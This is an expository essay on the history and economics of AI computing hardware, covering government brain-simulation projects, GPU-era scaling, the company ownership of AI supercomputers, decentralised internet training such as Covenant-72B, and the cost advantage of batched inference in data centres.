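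Ordinary computers were catching up with the special hardware built for Japan's Fifth Generation project. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, considered the project a considerable success as research, but wrote that commercial processors already equalled its earlier machines and that commercial multiprocessors might soon come close to the latest ones. According to Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, most foreign researchers saw the lack of competitive hardware as the main failure. The government offered the software free to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners, according to the New York Times article that Watkins reprinted in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

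The second case is a pair of European projects to simulate the brain. Blue Brain began in Lausanne in 2005 with Swiss government money and an IBM Blue Gene computer running at 2.3 × 10^13 operations per second. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, then proposed a much larger successor, the Human Brain Project. He set out the plan in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* (2012), writing that a machine running at 10^15 operations per second could simulate a rat's brain cell by cell. A human brain would take about 10^18, a speed he expected computers to reach around 2020. He thought the main limit would probably be funding.

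The European Union chose to fund the Human Brain Project in 2013. Mohr's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* described a machine to be built in stages for the German research centre at Jülich. The first stage would reach about 5 × 10^16 operations per second between 2016 and 2018, but the full simulation would need a machine capable of 10^18, expected in about 2021 or 2022. Frontier reached that speed on time, but it was a US Department of Energy machine in Tennessee.

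The Human Brain Project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports. More than 150 scientists had signed a letter protesting its management in 2014, and Markram lost the leadership the following year. Its researchers produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and models that surgeons are testing for epilepsy. Blue Brain closed in 2024. Its *Press Resources* lists a total of 70 million modelled neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

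The Human Brain Project was mainly about neuroscience and medicine, so it is weak evidence about AI. Still, the two projects suggest that governments would pay, since each cost about as much as the crash programme Moravec thought politically impossible. Money was scarce, but these governments also committed theirs to a particular theory of intelligence years before anyone could test it at full size. In the same 1998 commentary, the physicist Włodzisław Duch had cited the Fifth Generation to warn Moravec that a project could reach its speed target without producing much AI.

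### The graphics cards of 2012

In 2012, Quoc Le, Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google and Stanford reported training a neural network with about a billion adjustable connections on 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores in total. They trained it for three days on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces. Few universities could have borrowed 1,000 computers for an experiment like this.

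Later that year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet in a photo-labelling contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which gamers could buy for a few hundred dollars each.

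Adam Coates and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* (2013). They trained a network as large as Google's in a couple of days on three machines, each with four graphics chips, and connected the machines with fast links so that slow data transfer would not leave the chips idle. Within a year, a university laboratory could carry out a project that had needed the resources of one of the world's richest companies.

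At that point, Moravec's advice to wait for cheap hardware looked sound. But Coates and colleagues also used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion connections. Cheaper computing let a researcher repeat last year's experiment for less or run a larger one for the same money. Larger networks usually worked better, so companies had a reason to keep buying hardware.

Each GTX 580 had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so two could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^18 operations in six days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is at least 300 million times as many in just under 13 years, or growth by a factor of about 4.6 each year.

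*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a nearly identical rate of 4.2 times a year for the largest models between 2018 and 2024, and explains it as the product of two trends. The speed of the fastest company-owned machines roughly tripled each year, measured in whichever number format each chip handles fastest, and developers made their largest training runs 1.4 times longer each year.

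### Companies overtake governments

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that has chips suited to AI and is at least 1 per cent as fast as the current leader. Governments owned the leading machines until the early 2020s.

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
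|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing power in the data in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. The leading public machines became 1.9 times faster each year, but the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster. El Capitan, the largest public machine, was 22 per cent as fast as Colossus.

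The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The direction isn't in much doubt, because the missing systems are more likely to be private, given that governments publish more about their machines than companies do. A government or university can also use a machine it doesn't own by renting time on a company's computers, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips is too expensive for most academics.

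These figures can also be used to test Moravec's remark that time multiplies computing power while money only adds to it. Across all the leading machines, public and private, speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. Speed per dollar therefore improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, doubling every two and a half years instead of every year. The cost estimate for any one machine may be wrong by a factor of three, but the trend is clear enough. Most of the growth in speed came from larger budgets, which grew exponentially.

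At that slower rate, Moravec's model implies that twenty doublings take 50 years and that giving ten researchers $10 million of computing each saves about 17 years, up from seven at the faster rate. Waiting was a reasonable strategy only while prices fell as fast as they did in the late 1990s.

Spending has continued to rise since Pilz and colleagues finished collecting data. They projected that the leading machine of June 2026 would match 500,000 H100 chips and cost $14 billion in hardware. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as equal to about 700,000 H100s, with a capital cost of $35 billion including the buildings. This cost is 1,750 times the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought too valuable to use for AI.

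Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends the Fifth Generation project's budget about every four days, without adjusting for inflation. The figure includes both training and serving customers. Epoch AI could separate the two for 2025 using press reports of the company's finances. That year, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and $2.7 billion on answering customers' requests.

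### One model, many customers

Moravec compared the price of a machine with the wage of the person it would replace. For a single artificial worker on a single machine, the purchase makes sense only if

yearly cost of the machine < yearly wage of one person

A company that trains a model once and sells its use to many people faces a different condition:

(cost of training ÷ number of customers) + cost of serving one customer < what one customer pays

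If 10 million customers, a number chosen only for illustration, split $4.1 billion in training and research costs, each would pay $410. No employer would pay $4.1 billion to replace one clerk, but many people would pay a few hundred dollars a year for help with their work. Each customer's share of the training cost falls as the number of customers grows, so a larger market can support a larger training machine.

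Moravec and Bostrom both knew that software could be copied. Moravec's factory-trained robots depended on it, and Bostrom wrote that one AI could load another's "synaptic weight-matrix" and immediately match its performance. Neither used this to work out who would pay for the big machine. Moravec's omission is understandable, because he expected each working copy to need its own computer with the full 100 million MIPS, and copying the software doesn't make the hardware cheaper. Today, customers share the chips that run a large model by connecting to them over a network. If each customer needed exclusive use of those chips, the hardware would still be too expensive for most of them.

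Moravec's model also had no income before the final year. Its researchers spend $200 million a year and have nothing to sell until an AI reaches full human performance. In reality, customers paid for systems that fell well short of a human. Pilz and colleagues trace the surge of investment to products of the early 2020s, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. Revenue and publicity from these products attracted investors, whose money bought larger machines to train better models. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year, up from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). That would pay about a million researchers at the $100,000 salary in Moravec's model.

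Moravec had predicted such a cycle for robots, in which each small improvement would bring a commercial advantage. He was right that private investment would exceed government spending, but software that people use through a screen attracted that investment, rather than robots.

Even with revenue on this scale, the machines may not earn back their cost. In 2025 Anthropic's computing bill of $6.8 billion exceeded its revenue of $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference. The largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes this gap but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The developers' suppliers are also under financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft,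 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would begin to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year.

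## Many computers joined over the internet

If thousands of volunteers had each lent a computer they already owned, nobody would have needed to buy a $20 million machine for AI. The spread of the internet in the 1990s made such lending practical. It also encouraged a broader idea, that the network and its users might together become intelligent. Both ideas put AI on the internet, but they involve quite different hardware. Anyone can calculate how much data the computers in a volunteer network must exchange, because they run pieces of one program, but the same calculation isn't possible for a thinking network of people and computers, which has no single program.

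### A network that wakes up

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One was a single computer with superhuman intelligence. Another was that "large computer networks and their associated users" might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. He expected such intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

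People supply much of the intelligence in Vinge's network. He thought this approach was probably much easier than pure AI, because humans already have the abilities that are hardest to build. Of the projects of this kind that he listed, he thought the internet was advancing fastest. Such a network can work over slow connections because its human members do much of the thinking and exchange only messages.

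Other writers called the result a "global brain". In 1996 the cybernetics researchers Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed that the World Wide Web could learn somewhat as a brain does, by strengthening the links that readers followed most often. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to give the network a mind of its own. His company, Webmind, designed a system of many cooperating software agents that could run on several machines, but the company ran out of money in 2001. In his book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel proposed that programs of this kind would help a global brain emerge.

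There is no agreed test for whether a network of people and machines is intelligent as a whole, so nobody can score these forecasts as simply right or wrong. Internet users did turn out to matter a great deal to AI, but mostly as writers, because developers train language models largely on text from the web. The computation happens in data centres and produces a separate program that a company can copy and switch off.

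### One program on many home computers

The volunteer project that Bostrom described in 1997 aimed to get 10^13 operations per second from the computers of 100,000 people who installed a screen saver. The description fits SETI@home, which opened to the public in 1999 and searched radio telescope recordings for signs of other civilisations. The 1997 target was nearly seven times the speed of the fastest supercomputer in Bostrom's calculation. If he had started his growth curve from the network instead, his dates would have been 2.7 doublings earlier, or about three to four years. He treated volunteer computing only as an extra reason to expect computing power to keep growing.

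Radio searches suit volunteers' computers because each piece of a recording can be analyzed without results from the others. A central computer sends a piece to a volunteer's machine, which works on it for hours and returns a short list of candidate signals. Protein folding also splits well, because many computers can simulate separate possible movements of a molecule.

Folding@home, a project of this kind, showed that volunteers could assemble as much raw computing speed as a government. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that at its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and that it was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 operations per second. It reached that speed in 2020, two years before any machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

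Bostrom thought brain simulations "should by their nature be relatively easy to parallelize", since a brain is itself a great many slow units working at once. But neurons constantly signal to one another, and his own figures show how much traffic that would create. If 100,000 home computers shared 10^11 neurons, each would simulate a million of them:

10^6 neurons × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 5 × 10^8 bits per second

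A fast home modem of 1997 could send about 33,600 bits per second, roughly 15,000 times too few. The true requirement might be higher, because each neuron feeds thousands of others and some signals would have to go to several machines. It might be lower if a programmer kept closely connected neurons on the same computer. Delay is harder to fix. Bostrom's estimate used time steps of 10 milliseconds, but a message over the internet can take 100 milliseconds. A simulation that waited for every signal would run at a tenth of the brain's speed, however much bandwidth the volunteers had.

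He said the idea depended on better connections, such as optical fibre. In the same paper he suggested joining many moderately fast processors over a high-bandwidth local network, which is much closer to what companies eventually built.

### Why training splits badly

Training a neural network begins in much the same way as a radio search. Each machine takes a share of the data and calculates how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors. These proposed changes are the gradients. Before anyone can start the next step, however, the machines have to combine their results:

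new weights = old weights − step size × average of all machines' gradients

The next calculation starts from the new weights, so a machine that hasn't received the others' gradients can't do it correctly. If the machines never exchanged anything, each would train its own model on a small part of the data.

This method, data parallelism, needs only one exchange per step, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. Developers can also divide individual matrix multiplications between chips, but the chips must then exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so developers do this only over the fastest links inside a data centre.

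Even one exchange per step is far too much for a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and used up to 63 million of them in each step. That makes about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps), and each gradient is a 32-bit number:

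2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) = 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days

235,000 updates × 8 days = about 5,000 years

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. All of this time is spent on communication, and recruiting more volunteers wouldn't shorten it, because each would still have to exchange a full set of gradients at every step. To fit the communication into 100 days, the developer would have to cut the traffic roughly 20,000-fold.

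### Sending less, and less often

The largest saving comes from exchanging data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The machines then share the changes in their weights, average them and start again from a common model. With 500 local steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500, and the 5,000 years in the example become about 11.

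The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model learns somewhat less from the same computation. Epoch AI reports that this effect was small in the original experiments but grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre for the same result, but nobody has tested the method with that many.

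Participants can also round the numbers they send. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic eightfold, which would reduce the 11 years to about 16 months. Epoch AI puts the saving from 8-bit or 4-bit values at only two- to fourfold, which would be correct if the values started at 16 bits. Rounding makes each update less accurate. Some researchers have tried single-bit updates but have not yet shown that they work at large scale.

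A third way to send less data is to send only the largest changes. Each machine records what it left out or rounded away and adds it to its next update, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction still gets sent, but late.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined all three savings to train a language model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They divided the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each chunk. Every value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the chunk:

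(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 146

With one exchange every 30 steps, each participant's outgoing traffic was about 4,400 times smaller than in ordinary data parallelism. In each round, the participants computed for 20 minutes and communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time.

The bandwidth figures are less convincing. The paper says these 70 seconds assume that no participant exceeds 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. But one compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to send at 110 Mbps. Each participant also downloaded updates from up to 19 others, which would require about 4,000 Mbps to finish in 70 seconds. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight chips instead of the whole machine, which would roughly match the amount of data sent. If so, the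 run needed connections several times faster than the paper suggests, and much faster than most home connections.

The model performed respectably. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of common sense. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the two developers also used different data and training recipes. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

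### The participants were not households

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, could join the Covenant-72B run. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. They expected payment, and the organisers rewarded them according to the quality of their updates. The organisers coordinated the run through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

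Participants who are paid for their updates might copy someone else's or send useless ones, a problem a company doesn't have with its own machines. The organisers' software tested a sample of the updates by measuring the model's errors before and after applying each one. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. If it didn't, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably not done the assigned work.

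Ordinary data parallelism excludes home computers because each participant must hold the entire model. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, more than 80 times the memory of the RTX 5080, a thousand-dollar graphics card from 2025. Training takes much more memory, since the machine must also store gradients and other working values. Owners of single graphics cards can take part only if the organisers split up the model as well as the data.

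In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine with the next ones. This becomes more efficient as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the computation within each one, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The company Pluralis Research cut the traffic by a further factor of up to 100 by restricting the values that pass between layers to a small set of patterns. It trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network.

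The drawbacks are that each machine depends on its neighbours and that compression limits what one layer can pass to the next. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a much larger attempt by the company Macrocosmos in 2026. The company divided a model with 100 billion weights into 16 parts and ran three copies of each part, using 48 graphics chips in total across five American data centres. Compression reduced each message from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed the same chips would have reached side by side.

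Macrocosmos stopped the experiment after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run tested the system but did not produce a finished model. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B received would have taken almost four years. But one chip cost only $1.25 an hour to rent, compared with about $50 an hour for the eight-chip machine that a Covenant participant needed. Cruz lists home graphics cards as a later stage of the project, after mixed hardware and untrusted participants.

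Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than the initial training does. In this later stage, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and a machine can do that alone once it has a copy of the model. The copy can be two to five updates old, so the developer can send new weights while the machines keep working. Prime Intellect, another company in this field, used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, and those producing attempts did four times as much computation as those doing the training.

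Because the copies are outdated, their attempts reflect the current model slightly less accurately, and the trainers have to repeat some of the computation with the latest weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the distributed training caused this. The starting model, QwQ-32B, came from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the network added a final stage of training to a model that Alibaba had already paid for. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

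### How far behind the frontier

By December 2025, according to Epoch AI, the largest initial training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. That was about 1,000 times less than the largest models, such as Grok 4. The gap was closing, since internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the time to catch up would be:

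(20 ÷ 5)^t = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 = 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which would match a gap of about 2,000-fold. Counting from December 2025, that moves the date from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2031. The growth rate is the bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, and if that increase took a full five years, the rate was about 14-fold a year. Catching up would then take until the middle of 2032. The early runs were also tiny, and a 20-fold increase from a small base takes much less additional computing power than the same increase from a large one.

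Covenant-72B, which its developers announced in March 2026, did not extend the trend. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total was:

6 × 72 × 10^9 weights × 1.1 × 10^12 tokens = 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is within the range for the previous December. To stay on a 20-fold trend, someone would have to complete a run of about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026.

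Covenant-72B was still the largest completed run in late April, and the same network was planning a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article on a blockchain company's website. The network would need many more participants to train such a model. Twenty participants processing data at the rate in the Covenant paper would perform about 8 × 10^16 operations per second. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which for a trillion weights comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or nearly 50 years at that speed. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If this one used a thirtieth, training on the same number of tokens would still take more than a year and a half.

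Epoch AI gives a network speed ten times higher, 9 × 10^17 operations per second, and concludes that the network was 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The Covenant paper's batch sizes and round times imply that it was almost 4,000 times slower. Epoch AI's own estimate that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold also fits the lower speed better.

That estimate rests on two precedents. The first is Folding@home, which reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This is generous, because training rarely uses more than a fraction of a chip's full speed and, unlike training, Folding@home's work needed hardly any communication between computers. The second is Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The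 same money would buy a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Bitcoin's chips can't train AI, so the comparison shows only how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them for using it.

Epoch AI concludes that the networks' training runs could keep growing at their current rate of 20-fold a year for three to six years. But its estimate allows the runs to become only 50 to 5,000 times larger, which would take 1.3 to 2.8 years at that rate. The three-to-six-year figure fits fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the networks are gaining on the frontier, not how fast they are growing. Correcting this makes them less likely to catch up. After five years of fivefold annual growth, frontier runs would reach about 1.6 × 10^30 operations, 500 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Frontier growth may well slow before then, but the networks would probably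 run out of participants long before they caught up.

The world as a whole has no shortage of chips. By Epoch AI's count in December 2025, the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of them, and many of the others may stand idle for long periods. But their owners would have to prefer lending them to a shared project over renting them to a customer, and frontier companies can afford to build data centres that train models more efficiently.

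### One company, many buildings

The largest companies also train models across several sites, but they do so because a single location may not have enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for a network of many contributors without a central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Neither company has published the distances between the sites.

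These companies can lay their own optical fibre instead of relying on the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a system of 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. A 4,800-kilometre ring of cable would connect the sites, which would draw 10 gigawatts in total. They would train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each link would carry 6 × 10^15 bits per second, 100 million times the upload speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek example.

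Distance is not a great obstacle for a company that owns the data centres at both ends of the cable. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and sending the gradients at 16 bits per weight takes about another 190 milliseconds. The sites would need almost five seconds to process each batch of data, so waiting for the network would add at most 5 per cent to the training time, even without any of the methods for reducing traffic. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

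Companies can also use the methods that need less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Each region worked at its own pace, so a broken chip in one did not stop the others. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with the method scored 64.1 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 64.4 per cent for those trained with ordinary data parallelism.

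This success also weakens the case that internet networks will overtake the large companies. Kryś and colleagues point out that the biggest operators can quickly adopt any technique that helps scattered computers train together, and they have far more chips to use it on. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power, since a single site is simpler to run and allows methods that need more communication. Dividing the work between sites would not make a frontier run hard for a regulator to find. The smallest of the 23 data centres in Epoch AI's plan would have a capacity of 300 megawatts, and all 23 would belong to the same project.

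## Computing as a rented service

A company that has trained a model could sell copies of it, as Moravec expected robot manufacturers to do. The largest AI developers instead run the model on servers they own or rent, and sell its output. The idea of renting out computing is older than the personal computer, but the people who predicted it mostly had programmers and office software in mind. They argued that a shared machine is idle less often, which explains only a small part of why language models are so much cheaper to share.

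### The computer utility

In a 1959 memorandum, which he later put online (McCarthy 1996), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that MIT let many people use one computer at the same time, an arrangement called time-sharing. He argued that nothing else could provide quick responses at a bearable cost. The machine would "attend to other customers while one customer is reacting to some output".

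Two years later, at MIT's centennial, he said that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes his expectation that subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used and that some would sell services to others. Amazon's cloud business works in much the same way.

McCarthy was one of the founders of AI research, but his forecast was about people writing programs, who handed in punched cards and waited hours or days for the output. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that he had expected time-sharing to be the dominant way of using computers by 1965, but Stanford's undergraduates did not switch to it until 1976. He blamed IBM for leaving the necessary features out of most of its 1960s computers, and programmers for adding features to their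 systems without removing the inefficiencies.

The cost of communication was another obstacle. *The Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1967) observed that computing had become so cheap that the main expense of a shared machine was connecting its users. In 1970 McCarthy described home terminals that would let people read, shop and send messages through a distant computer, and he too thought cost was holding these terminals back. If processors get cheaper faster than telephone lines do, users are better off buying a processor, and over the next two decades they bought personal computers.

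The idea returned in the mid-1990s with the web. Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, proposed a "network computer" for about $500 that would load its programs and documents from a server. The device's own processor would still run the programs, so the server would mainly provide storage. Few people bought such machines, partly because ordinary PCs soon cost less than $1,000. Ellison correctly predicted that people would keep their documents on somebody else's servers, but he was selling a machine for office work rather than for running AI.

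### Carr's switch and Kuffner's robots

In a 2005 article, the writer Nicholas Carr predicted that companies would stop owning computers and buy computing from utility providers. The article led to his book *The Big Switch* (2008), according to his Rough Type blog post *The end of corporate computing, revisited*. Companies had built their data centres for peak demand and used them only about 20 per cent of the time. In Xconomy's interview *IT Matters* (2008), Carr said large firms would need years to close their own data centres and would mix owned and rented computing for the next 10 or 20 years. He didn't know whether four companies would run everything or many smaller ones would share the work.

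Most of this was accurate. Ten years after the 2005 article, Carr noted on Rough Type that Amazon would have lost a lot of money that quarter without its cloud business. He also came closer to AI than the earlier forecasters. When the interviewer asked about the Google founders' hopes of giving their databases artificial intelligence, Carr called this more realistic than it had been in 1968. He expected programming to change so that "we train computers to see patterns", because so much data and so many processors were now connected, but he did not expect a copy of human intelligence. This describes machine learning fairly well, but he was talking about Google, and his case for renting did not depend on it.

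James Kuffner, a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist working at Google, had AI in mind from the start. Kuffner (2010), in *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, proposed moving a robot's heavy computation into a data centre. The robot would send a photograph of an object and receive its name, its likely weight and friction, and instructions for gripping it. Robots could then be lighter and cheaper, with longer battery life, and owners would never have to upgrade the processor. One robot's experience could also help all the others. Mobile connections had become about 2,400 times faster in ten years, so he thought the network was nearly ready.

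This reversed Moravec's design, which put the robot's whole mind on board. Kuffner was right that recognising objects, understanding speech and translating would move to data centres, and home voice assistants now work largely this way. His slides also listed delay and limited bandwidth as the weaknesses of controlling a robot remotely. An internet delay of 100 milliseconds is too long for a robot that is losing its balance, so at least the fastest reactions have to stay on board. His examples of heavy computation were mostly databases, maps and searches, such as a Rubik's cube calculation that took 35 years of processor time. He did not describe one large trained model that would do many of these jobs.

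McCarthy and Carr both expected sharing to save money by filling idle time. If a company uses its machines 20 per cent of the time, sharing can make them at most five times cheaper. The savings on ordinary software could be hard to see. In MIT Technology Review's example, email for 50 employees cost at least $3,250 in hardware and software, or $6,000 a year as a rented service. Renting was cheaper only after counting staff, repairs and air conditioning. None of these forecasters described a machine that becomes hundreds of times cheaper to use because its customers all need the same numbers at once.

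### Reading the weights once for many people

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory, meaning the weights that take part in computing that token. The weights are far too large to keep next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip fetches them again for the next token. This sets a limit on the speed for one user:

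tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Take a model with 32 billion weights, all of them active, stored at 4 bits or half a byte each. It fills 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page describes a home graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits. The card's memory can deliver 1.79 terabytes per second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, which gives:

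1.79 × 10^12 ÷ (16 × 10^9) = 112 tokens per second

That is faster than anyone reads, but more than 99 per cent of the card's arithmetic capacity goes unused while its circuits wait for data. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the card performs about 7 × 10^12 operations per second, compared with its rating of 1.68 × 10^15 for 4-bit numbers.

A server avoids this waste by answering many people together. It fetches a weight once, uses it for every conversation in the group and then fetches the next one. Engineers call the group a batch. (In McCarthy's day, "batch processing" meant running one person's job after another, the practice he wanted to replace.) The time for one step depends on whichever of these takes longer:

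time to read the weights = bytes per weight × number of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

time for the arithmetic = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ peak FLOP/s

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets the two equal to find the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit:

batch size = peak FLOP/s × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The number of weights cancels out, so in this simple case the threshold batch size depends only on the chip and the number format. Below that size, adding a user takes no extra time, and the cost per token falls in proportion to the number of users. Above it, adding users makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the same rule to price models, assuming a batch of 64.

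Rubin, the current data-centre chip from NVIDIA, has a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second and performs 35 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The company also advertises 50 × 10^15, but that figure depends on skipping zeros. The batch size is therefore:

35 × 10^15 × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 19.2 × 10^12) = 456

With the same 32-billion-weight model, the two chips compare as follows.

| | Home card, one person | Rubin, one person | Rubin, 456 people |
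|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each person | 112 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Tokens per second in total | 112 | 1,200 | 547,000 |
| Share of arithmetic capacity in use | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% |

The shared chip produces about 4,900 times as many tokens as the home card. Faster memory multiplies output by 11, and sharing multiplies it by another 456. If the data-centre chip cost 100 times as much to buy and run, each token would still be about 49 times cheaper.

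The data centre also uses far less electricity for the same output. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip including its share of the other equipment. The home card can draw 575 watts, not counting the rest of the computer. At those figures, each Rubin chip uses about four times the power of the home card and produces thousands of times the output.

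By the same formula, the home card could also handle a batch of about 235 conversations, but a household seldom has that many to run at once. Someone running ten AI agents in parallel would get some of the benefit of batching.

Idle time adds to the difference. If a home card generates text for only one hour a day, each token accounts for up to 24 times as much of the purchase price as it would if the card ran constantly. A service with customers in many time zones can keep its chips in use for more of the day, which is the saving McCarthy had in mind in 1959.

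### Where the simple formula breaks down

These are theoretical maximums. Erdil assumes real chips sustain about 70 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of their rated bandwidth. Losses of that size would barely change the best batch size, but they would cut a single user's speed by a quarter. Other complications matter more, and most reduce the advantage of sharing.

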